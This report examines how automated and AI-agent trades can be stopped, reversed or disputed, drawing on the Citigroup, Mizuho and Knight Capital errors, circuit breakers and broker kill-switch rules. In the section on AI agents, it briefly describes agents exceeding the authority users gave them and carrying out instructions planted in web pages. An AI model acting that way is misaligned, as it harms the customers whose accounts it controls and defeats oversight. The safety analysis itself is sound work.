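# Intervention and Contestability Rights over Autonomous AI Agents in Markets

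## When an automated trade can be stopped, reversed or disputed

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to place orders on financial markets. Usually, a programmer writes rules about time, price and volume in advance, and the program buys or sells when the rules apply. Stock exchanges began to route orders by computer in the early 1970s, and by 2010 programs accounted for most trading in US shares. AI agents are newer systems that can take actions through tools, such as placing an order or making a payment, as well as producing text.

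Both kinds of program make mistakes, as do the people who instruct them, and a large mistaken order can do its damage within minutes. The remedies depend mainly on how far the order has got. Early on, someone can block or cancel it at little cost. Once the trade has a second party, who may have acted in good faith, the remaining options are to void the trade, make the opposite trade or pay compensation.

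### The life of an order

In the table, the principal is the person or firm the program acts for, and the venue is the exchange or other organised system that matches buyers with sellers.

| Stage | What happens | Remedies left | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The principal states what they want | Change or withdraw it | Principal |
| Decision | A person or program picks the security, size and timing | Set limits, require approval, switch the program off | Principal, developer, broker |
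| Order | A message goes through the broker to the venue | Block it on the way; cancel whatever has not yet traded | Principal, broker, venue |
| Execution | The venue matches the order with someone else's | Halt further trading; void the trade; make the opposite trade | Venue or regulator; principal for the opposite trade |
| Clearing | A clearing house works out who owes what and stands between the two sides | Change the form of settlement; make the opposite trade | Clearing house; principal |
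| Settlement | Shares and money change hands | Make the opposite trade; claim compensation | Principal; courts |

Two regulators later reconstructed an order that Citigroup's British trading subsidiary placed on 2 May 2022, so the case shows the early stages minute by minute. A person made the mistake, and a conventional algorithm that did not use AI carried it out.

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares. One tool for building such baskets of shares was down, so the trader filled in the order form by hand. The form had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. One unit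 cost about $7,684, so the basket came to 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that should have multiplied the units by the index price. But a data feed had failed, so the system used −1 as the price and the field displayed minus 58 million. The trader saw the number they expected and clicked "Execute".

Until that click, nobody outside Citi could see the basket, and Citi could have withdrawn it at no cost. Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can block an order at this stage, before it reaches the venue. Citi had hard blocks, and soft blocks that a trader could override. The system listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks, in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader clicked past the soft ones. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the controls stopped $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to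 an algorithm that sells a large order in portions over the day. (The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the amount let through at $196 billion.) The desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citi's American desk had used one for about nine years.

Further controls inside the algorithm suspended 242 of the 284 orders that reached it, but it kept executing the other 42. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen for an unrelated reason, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, and found a short one of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, roughly fifteen minutes after entering it. Citi had by then sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had dipped for a few minutes. The controls stopped nearly all of the mistaken basket, and less than a third of one per cent of it was sold, but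 that was still 24 times what the trader meant to sell. Regulators acted afterwards, fining Citi £33.9 million and £27.8 million.

Only the part of an order that has not yet traded can be cancelled. After execution, the venue may void ("bust") or reprice the trade under its rules, or the seller can buy the shares back at the current market price.

Clearing makes a mistake even harder to isolate. In the United States, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) receives trades from more than fifty venues. According to its *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), it combines each member's purchases and sales of a stock into one net figure and takes the other side of each member's obligation. A mistaken sale is therefore no longer a separate debt to a particular buyer. Shares usually change hands one day after the trade, down from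 two before 28 May 2024. Since 28 June 2026, according to A-Team Insight's *NSCC Goes Live with 24×5 Clearing*, NSCC has operated around the clock from Sunday evening to Friday evening and guaranteed overnight trades immediately, so a trade made by a program at three in the morning can be guaranteed before anyone at the firm has looked at it.

A clearing house can still change the way a trade settles, though it rarely does. In December 2005 a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities, meaning to sell one share of the newly listed company J-Com for ¥610,000, offered 610,000 shares at ¥1. That was more shares than J-Com had, as Euromoney's *Japan: TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder* pointed out. *Mizuho Securities loses $223m in trading error* reported that Mizuho tried to offset the sale by buying shares back, but it could not buy shares that did not exist. The clearing house therefore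 made Mizuho pay ¥912,000 in cash for each share it owed, which it called an extraordinary step, according to The Japan Times (2005). Mizuho had sold at ¥672,000 and below, so it lost at least ¥240,000 on every share it settled that way. Its total loss was around ¥40 billion.

Settlement finality is the point after which the system that moved the money or shares cannot undo the transfer. Anyone who lost money on the trade can then only make the opposite trade or claim compensation from someone who owes it.

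### Intervention and contestability

Intervention is the power to watch, limit, pause, stop or reverse what an automated system does, for example by blocking an order. Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by the system to challenge its action, for example by suing, and have someone review it, correct it or pay compensation for it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision already made. They separate it from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better result next time. Their definition fits a refused loan better than a share sale, because a settled trade may be impossible to revoke, in which case compensation has to count as an answer to the challenge. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) includes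 operators and third parties among those who may challenge a decision. Markets need that breadth because every mistaken trade has a counterparty. The practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the powers of review and intervention are inseparable. This seems right for whoever operates the system, since Citi's monitoring staff could hardly stop an order they had not recognised as a mistake. But the people affected by the system can have either power without the other.

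Mizuho could not intervene to stop its mistaken order, but it could contest the loss afterwards. Its staff noticed the error within minutes and sent several cancellations, but none worked. The exchange's system treated an order priced outside the day's limits as an order at the limit, here ¥572,000, and a software fault made cancellations of such an order fail while buy orders were still matching against it. The Tokyo Stock Exchange first blamed Mizuho for filling in the cancellation wrongly, then admitted the fault. Mizuho sued, and in 2013 the Tokyo High Court upheld an award of about ¥10.7 billion because the exchange had failed to suspend trading promptly, The Japan Times (2013) reported. The ruling came more than seven years after the error, and the award covered about a quarter of the loss.

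In January 2021, the American app-based broker Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and other "meme stocks" and let them only sell. Heavy buying of these stocks had driven up the collateral that brokers must post while trades await settlement. Just after 5 a.m. on 28 January, Robinhood learned that the clearing house wanted more than $3 billion extra by 10 a.m., which the clearing house soon cut to about $734 million. Customers sued, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their claims in *In re: January 2021 Short Squeeze Trading Litigation* (2023). The court held that the customer agreement allowed Robinhood to refuse any order at its sole discretion and without notice, and that the broker had no duty in tort to protect customers from purely economic loss. It assumed that the agreement was valid because the plaintiffs had not argued that it was unenforceable.

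Exchanges in the United States have stronger protection from lawsuits than a contract would give them. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq Stock Market, Inc.* (2005), the Second Circuit held that exchanges have absolute immunity when they use the regulatory powers that federal law delegates to them, even against a claim of fraud. According to Go Syfert's digest of the case, the investor had sued over the timing of Nasdaq's announcement that it would cancel certain trades. In the United States, a firm in Mizuho's position would probably have had to show that the exchange's failure to halt trading was not regulation.

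### What an AI agent changes

Execution algorithms like Citi's follow a formula. A common one splits a large order into pieces according to how much of each share usually trades at different times of day. An engineer can read the formula beforehand and work out what it will do with a given order.

Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents pursue goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". The types that brokers have begun to explore, according to Ruppert, include agents that devise and execute trading strategies. One risk Ruppert lists is that an agent may exceed the authority its user gave it, or meant to give it.

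A customer might tell an agent to "cut my exposure to Europe". No order form has a field for that instruction, so checks on form fields won't catch a misreading. The agent chooses its tools as it works, and may read news pages, query the account, write a short program and then send orders. The customer agreed to all this without knowing the sequence, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats as a basic weakness of approving a broad tool or account before work begins. Steps that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. A stranger can also plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the agent may carry them out with the customer's authority. Agents also make simple mistakes. An AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026).

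Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. If a model produces a request to sell shares, no shares are sold until conventional software, which holds the account's password or digital key, sends the order. Revoking the key, closing the account or cutting the connection therefore blocks further orders, whatever the model produces.

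The difficulty is knowing when to intervene. *Authorization Architectures* describes a trade-off between placing a check close to the model, where it has the context of the task but is easier to bypass, and placing it close to the account or the exchange, where it is hard to evade but can confirm only that a valid customer is placing a valid order. A broker's cap on order size would have stopped Citi's $444 billion basket, but it would not stop an agent from selling the wrong $58 million of shares. An obvious addition is to ask the customer to approve each step, but too many requests lead people to approve without thinking, as happened with Citi's pop-up, which involved no AI.

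### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a matter of engineering. A switch also needs rules about who may use it and on what grounds. Perez accordingly asks four things of any arrangement for stopping a system:

1. What is it technically possible to stop, where, how fast, and with what side effects? (Perez's term is "technical affordances".)
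2. Who may stop it, under what conditions, and how can others contest the stop? ("Interruption authority".)
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop? ("Epistemic triggers".)
4. Whose knowledge counts in recognising the danger and judging that evidence? ("Epistemic standing".)

Perez argues that nobody can stop an AI agent completely, since the developer, the firm that deploys it and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only a part. An escalator, by contrast, has a red stop button that anyone present may press, and a passer-by can see the hazard and knows enough to act. Perez tests the argument against some 1,400 recorded AI incidents and forty governance instruments.

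Citi's order falls somewhere in between. The whole order could technically be stopped before 08:56, but only the unsold part after that. The trader could override soft blocks and cancel the order, while a separate execution desk decided whether suspended orders resumed.

The triggers were poor. One control suspended selling in a stock only after its price had moved 15 per cent. The desk had raised that threshold from 5 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. The soft limit on the basket's total value did produce a warning, but because market data was missing, the warning stated only that the value "cannot be found", and it appeared at the bottom of the 711 messages.

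The execution desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. When prices fell, its staff searched the newswires for the cause. The trader, the only person who knew what the order was supposed to be, happened to look at the right screen and cancelled the orders. Another risk team emailed about them at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation.

When an AI agent trades for a retail customer, it is the customer who has to stop a trade, and the customer may be asleep. In Perez's first scenario of a failed stop, for example, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its principal can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

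## Circuit breakers and market-wide halts since 1987

If a firm fails to catch its own runaway order, the venue can still stop trading. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in one security, or in a whole market, when prices move past a set limit. Neither the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) nor the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where share-index futures trade, had one in October 1987, according to the Chicago Fed. On October 19th, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

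### Why the 1987 crash led to planned halts

President Reagan asked a group led by the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that the fall began with ordinary bad news about a large trade deficit and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. Portfolio insurance, a strategy in which pension funds and other institutions tried to cap their losses by selling shares or index futures as prices fell, then made the fall much worse. The insurers sold mechanically, whatever the price, and other traders who saw more selling coming sold ahead of them. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

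Each insurer had assumed that it would find buyers when it needed them. An insurer selling alone could have done so, but there were not enough buyers for all the insurers on the same afternoon. The task force called the assumption an "illusion of liquidity". American shares lost about $1 trillion in value during the crash, though only 3 per cent of them changed hands.

By midday on 20 October 1987, the markets were closing without a plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) describes halts in numerous individual stocks and uncoordinated suspensions on the options and futures exchanges, amid rumours that clearing houses had failed. Brady's group argued that halts designed in advance would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also argued that a halt had to cover shares, options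 and index futures together, because traders constantly bought in whichever was cheaper and sold in another, making the three in effect one market.

The breakers that followed in October 1988 stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls were then equal to about 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices rose but the point levels did not change, so by July 1996 they were equal to only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points, which was still too low. On 27 October 1997, at 2:36 p.m., a fall of 4.54 per cent tripped the breaker for the first time. Every firm that the SEC staff interviewed thought trading should have continued, and most had just waited out the half-hour halt.

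In 1998 the exchanges began setting the trigger levels as percentages of the Dow. In 2013 they adopted the present levels, which use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. *Stock market circuit breakers*, the SEC's page for investors, lists the present levels as follows, measured from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
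| 7 per cent (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each level can halt the market only once a day, so after a 7 per cent halt, trading stops again only if the index's fall for the day reaches 13 per cent.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The market-wide breaker did not trigger during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the event that did most to shape the present rules. The Dow fell about 9 per cent that afternoon, short of the 10 per cent threshold then in force. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because under the SEC rules of 1998 that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m., and the worst of the crash came at about 2:45 p.m.

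The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about European government debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, as a hedge. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

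High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began to sell, largely passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's number.

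CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, recorded that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, while the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. That set off an automatic check called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds. When the market reopened, buyers had returned, and the price went on to rise by more than 40 points. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51 p.m. So the pause worked by giving other people's programs time to put in new buy orders, without removing the seller.

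Some traders reject the regulators' explanation. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex runs a feed of all exchange quotes, called the fund's program a red herring. The five-second pause did not depend on knowing the cause, though the cause matters for assigning blame.

Individual shares had no such protection across all venues. CME Group pointed out that when the NYSE slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market had reopened and begun to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had foreseen part of the problem in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). In the paper's model, traders who expect a halt on the main market move to a smaller one, but a halt stops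 both markets once triggered. In 2010, trading continued on the other venues. That October, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits and similar brief pauses across all share markets.

### Limit up-limit down, step by step

The SEC approved the limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan, a rule for single shares, on 31 May 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The plan prevents trades on every American exchange outside a band around a share's recent price. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent either way. If such a share has been trading at $100 and a faulty program starts to sell it heavily, the plan initially prevents trades below $95.

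1. The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes, here $100. The band therefore runs from $95 to $105.
2. The program's orders use up the buyers at $99, $98 and so on down to $95. No venue may execute a trade below that, so unsold shares pile up on offer at $95. Once the lowest offer on any exchange equals the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state".
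3. A 15-second clock starts. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel them, ordinary trading resumes.
4. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five.
5. Trading then reopens everywhere. If the pause runs into the last ten minutes of the day, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing procedure instead.

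Sometimes the best bid falls below the lower price limit while the lowest offer is still above it. If the bid is $94.50 and the offer is $96, for example, nobody can trade at $94.50 and the 15-second clock does not start, but the listing exchange may still declare a pause if trading looks abnormal.

Because the band moves with the market, a sudden fall triggers a pause but a slow one may not. A share that fell by a steady 1 per cent a minute would stay roughly 3 per cent below its reference price, well inside the band, and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. The band for large shares also doubles in width for the last 25 minutes of the day.

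Other venues use variations on this idea. On Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, an order that would break through the price limit may trade in part, up to the limit, while the market stays open. Otherwise the exchange stops trading in the share and restarts it with an auction, according to *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026). In futures markets, CME Group's *Velocity Logic* responds to how far the price moves within a set time. It can cancel the order responsible and leave the market open for everyone else, but only for certain types of order.

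The American rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening because of worries about China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a single share. Many of the underlying shares were paused or late to open, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth and stopped bidding for them. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which led to more pauses. Each pause followed the rule, but together the pauses deprived traders of the prices they needed to value other securities.

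### Can a halt speed up the fall?

Traders have long suspected that a circuit breaker pulls prices towards its trigger level, and call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) worked out how this could happen by comparing models of the same market with and without a breaker.

An investor may be willing to hold a large number of shares only because some can be sold if the news gets worse. A halt prevents that, so the investor sells early as the market nears the trigger. Buyers also risk being stuck with the shares, so they want a lower price, which brings the trigger closer and gives the next investor a reason to sell. In the model, prices swing more as the trigger approaches, and large falls become more likely than large rises. An early version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that having a circuit breaker makes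 the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move in its main share index and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The index hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of about two percentage points would lock them in until the following morning. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on 4 and 7 January and concluded that the breakers had failed.

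The American halts of 1997 had a similar design, since the 550-point trigger ended the session if it tripped in the last hour. After trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., large shares fell by about 0.10 per cent a minute, ten times the morning's rate, and the market closed at 3:30. Nearly every firm told the SEC staff that the 550-point level had acted as a magnet. The staff were more cautious, because the fall did not accelerate steadily and frightened investors might have sold just as fast without a breaker. The evidence for a magnet effect at the 350-point level was weaker, because the Dow had come within seven points of it at 1:59 p.m. and then risen by about 70.

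Because there were so few halts to study, Chen's group looked at near misses, using every E-mini trade from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and that volatility rose fastest close to it, broadly as the model predicts. These figures have the same weakness that the SEC staff saw in 1997, because a market that is down 6 per cent has usually had alarming news, and some of the extra volatility would occur without a breaker.

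The best evidence in favour of halts comes from March 2020, when the pandemic tripped the 7 per cent breaker on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market and done no harm. The index did not reach the 13 per cent level on any of the four days. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that returns steadied after trading resumed, and that traders tended to hold back just before a halt, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Both findings come from the industry that runs the breakers. The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from six large financial firms.

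March 2020 was also a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after index futures had hit their 5 per cent limit overnight. On 16 March the index crossed 7 per cent one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions, so traders had little time to sell in fear of a halt. The market approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The halts were never meant to prevent large losses, and the index closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent on the first three days with halts. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious sign of a malfunctioning market and that it would probably have coped without the halts.

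The two sides agree more about how to design circuit breakers than about March 2020. A circuit breaker does harm if ordinary bad news can trigger it, or if a second trigger just below the first shuts the market for the day. The current American levels avoid both faults fairly well. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the 7 per cent level to 5 per cent to match the overnight futures limit, but decided against it because earlier triggers had been too low. CME instead widened its overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also began reopening index futures five minutes before shares after a halt, to give share traders a reference price.

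### Halts in a market of AI agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports experiments on a simulated market in which 400 to 800 agents built on language models traded through price shocks and a fake headline. In the halts it tested, conventional software outside the language model stopped the agents themselves when prices moved unusually. In an hour with no shock, 400 agents running on DeepSeek triggered 0.6 halts on average. Agents running on Google's Gemini, which moved prices more because they tended to buy after falls, triggered 2.4 an hour under the same rule. Raising the threshold cut these false halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Chen's advice to set a breaker according to a market's normal volatility may therefore mean resetting it when traders switch to another model.

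The simulation also tested a loss limit, under which an agent stopped trading once it had lost 3 per cent of a full position. The limit kept the agents from deepening either of two price shocks. The paper recommends that such a limit make an agent stop trading, rather than make it sell its holdings as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

However, controls on individual agents have to cover nearly all of them. One check stopped agents from acting on a headline until another source confirmed it. When a random quarter of 800 agents lacked this check, the fake headline still crashed the market in 80 to 100 per cent of runs. A halt by the exchange applies to every trader on it, whether or not their own controls work.

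### What a price trigger cannot do

That reach is possible because a circuit breaker depends only on the price. In Perez's terms it has a very simple epistemic trigger, and it cannot distinguish a mistake from a sensible reaction to bad news. Chen would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorder as well. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes breakers as still poorly understood, although they are the standard tool against market runs, in which investors rush to sell because others are selling.

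A mistake that barely moves the price won't trip a breaker. If an AI agent misreads an instruction and sells a customer's $40,000 of Apple shares, the sale is too small to trigger a halt, though the customer's loss may be serious. The breakers also don't cover an agent that trades shares at 3 a.m. The single-share bands operate from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the market-wide breaker does not cover extended trading hours, according to *5 things you should know about*, a guide from the trading firm Optiver.

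A price trigger also does not show who caused a fall. After the flash crash, regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings, which is partly why the SEC later required a single audit trail of orders across the whole market.

A halt also gives no one a right of redress. Suppose a customer's agent sells at $95 in the seconds before a pause, and the share reopens at $100. The sale stands because $95 was inside the band, and the customer has no right to a review or compensation under the limit up-limit down rule. The rule also provides no remedy for someone who wanted to sell during the pause and had to accept a lower price afterwards. Either could sue the exchange, but in the United States the exchange's immunity would probably defeat the claim.

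## Trading limits and kill switches inside firms since 2010

A circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved, and it halts trading for everyone. A firm that checks its own orders can catch a mistake earlier without interrupting other traders. In January 2010, the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers to run such checks, and it adopted the rule that November, six months after the flash crash.

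### What an American broker must check

Only members can send orders to a stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker, whose identifying code goes on each order. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use that code to send orders straight to the exchange. In the most extreme version, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, and the broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about until later. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

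The new rule, Rule 15c3-5 or the Market Access Rule, ended naked access. Before an order leaves, the broker's controls must block it if the order:

- would take the customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- has a price or size outside set limits, or seems to duplicate earlier orders;
- breaks a regulation that applies before an order goes in;
- is for a security that the customer or broker may not trade;
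- comes from someone without permission to use the system.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of each trade. The rule covers orders that a program generates as well as those that a person types, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). It therefore also applies to orders from a customer's AI agent. Brokers may rely on manual checks only for trades that involve no electronic system, such as those written on paper tickets on the exchange floor.

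These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC had learned that some brokers accepted customers' assurances that the customers had suitable checks of their own. A customer who trades at high speed has a reason to keep checks light, since each one can add a delay, but the broker is responsible for every order that carries its code. A limit that the customer can raise also doesn't protect the broker when the customer's systems fail. Therefore, only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier if the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker controls the settings. It may also hand certain regulatory checks to another broker that knows the end customer better, but it must run the financial checks itself.

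The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, but the broker must be able to show why it chose a figure and how that figure "meaningfully limits" its exposure, as the SEC staff put it. This flexibility suits firms of different sizes, but it also lets a broker satisfy the rule on paper with a limit too high to stop much. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide to what its examiners find, still lists unreasonable limits among the common failings. Other brokers leave some types of order out of their price checks or let an exchange set their limits.

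### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost control of its order router about a year after the rule took effect. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight Capital's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on again.

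In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order scheme due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but on the eighth the marker started Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million on them.

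Knight had an hour and a half to prevent this. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

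Knight stayed connected to the market while its technology team looked for the fault. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Going back to an earlier version is a common response to a faulty release, but the earlier version contained Power Peg, so those seven servers began sending unwanted orders as well.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In Perez's terms, Knight was technically able to stop the system but had not agreed on a trigger for doing so.

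Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that they complied. The review confirmed that the existing controls worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight ran most of its checks for mistaken orders before orders reached SMARS, when there were 212 ordinary customer orders to check. It had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had gone in. It did cap the price of child orders, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

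Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system but did not look for similar gaps elsewhere. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight's loss averaged just over $10 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second. Its unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, grew by about $148 million a minute. The table shows estimates of what Knight would have lost if it had stopped sooner, assuming that the positions grew steadily and that the loss was always about 7 per cent of their value.

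| Point at which trading stops | Time from the opening | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limit of $2 million | Under 1 second | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| A firm-wide limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person disconnects SMARS after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| A person disconnects SMARS after 20 minutes | 20 minutes | $3 billion | $204 million |
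| What happened | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because Knight's own trading pushed prices against it and a smaller position would have cost less per share to unwind. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the volume. The failed repair also spread the fault to more servers, so orders may have gone out faster towards the end.

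Even so, the estimates suggest that either kind of stop would have avoided most of the loss. Disconnecting the router by hand after five minutes would have saved about $400 million, and an illustrative automatic limit of $100 million would have saved about $450 million. The account's actual limit of $2 million would have worked even faster, but a firm of Knight's size might have hit a limit that low on an ordinary busy day.

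Such a limit also has to count orders that have not yet traded. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored outstanding orders, so a program could have sent orders for far more than the limit before its trades started to count. Knight already had automatic stops in one trading group, where strategies shut down when their losses or gains passed a limit, but it had not connected anything similar to SMARS.

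### The European rules on kill switches

The American rule deals mainly with blocking orders before they are sent, while European Union law also covers cancelling orders already sent. Since January 2018, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue, an ability known in the regulation as "kill functionality".

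A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise it could stop one faulty program only by cancelling every order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU securities regulator's answer to an industry question, allows a firm to use several switches and procedures instead of a single physical button. One decision must still be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any chosen part of them, at once.

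A full kill switch blocks new orders as well as cancelling open ones, because a program whose orders are cancelled may send more. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market. Firms also need a plan for managing the positions left behind. If Knight had used a perfect kill switch after 20 minutes, it would still have had to unwind about $3 billion of unwanted positions. An AI agent stopped between two trades can leave a similar problem.

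The pre-trade controls are more specific than the American ones. Firms must limit the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages they send to a venue. They must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This control would have cut off Power Peg in SMARS even though each child order looked normal.

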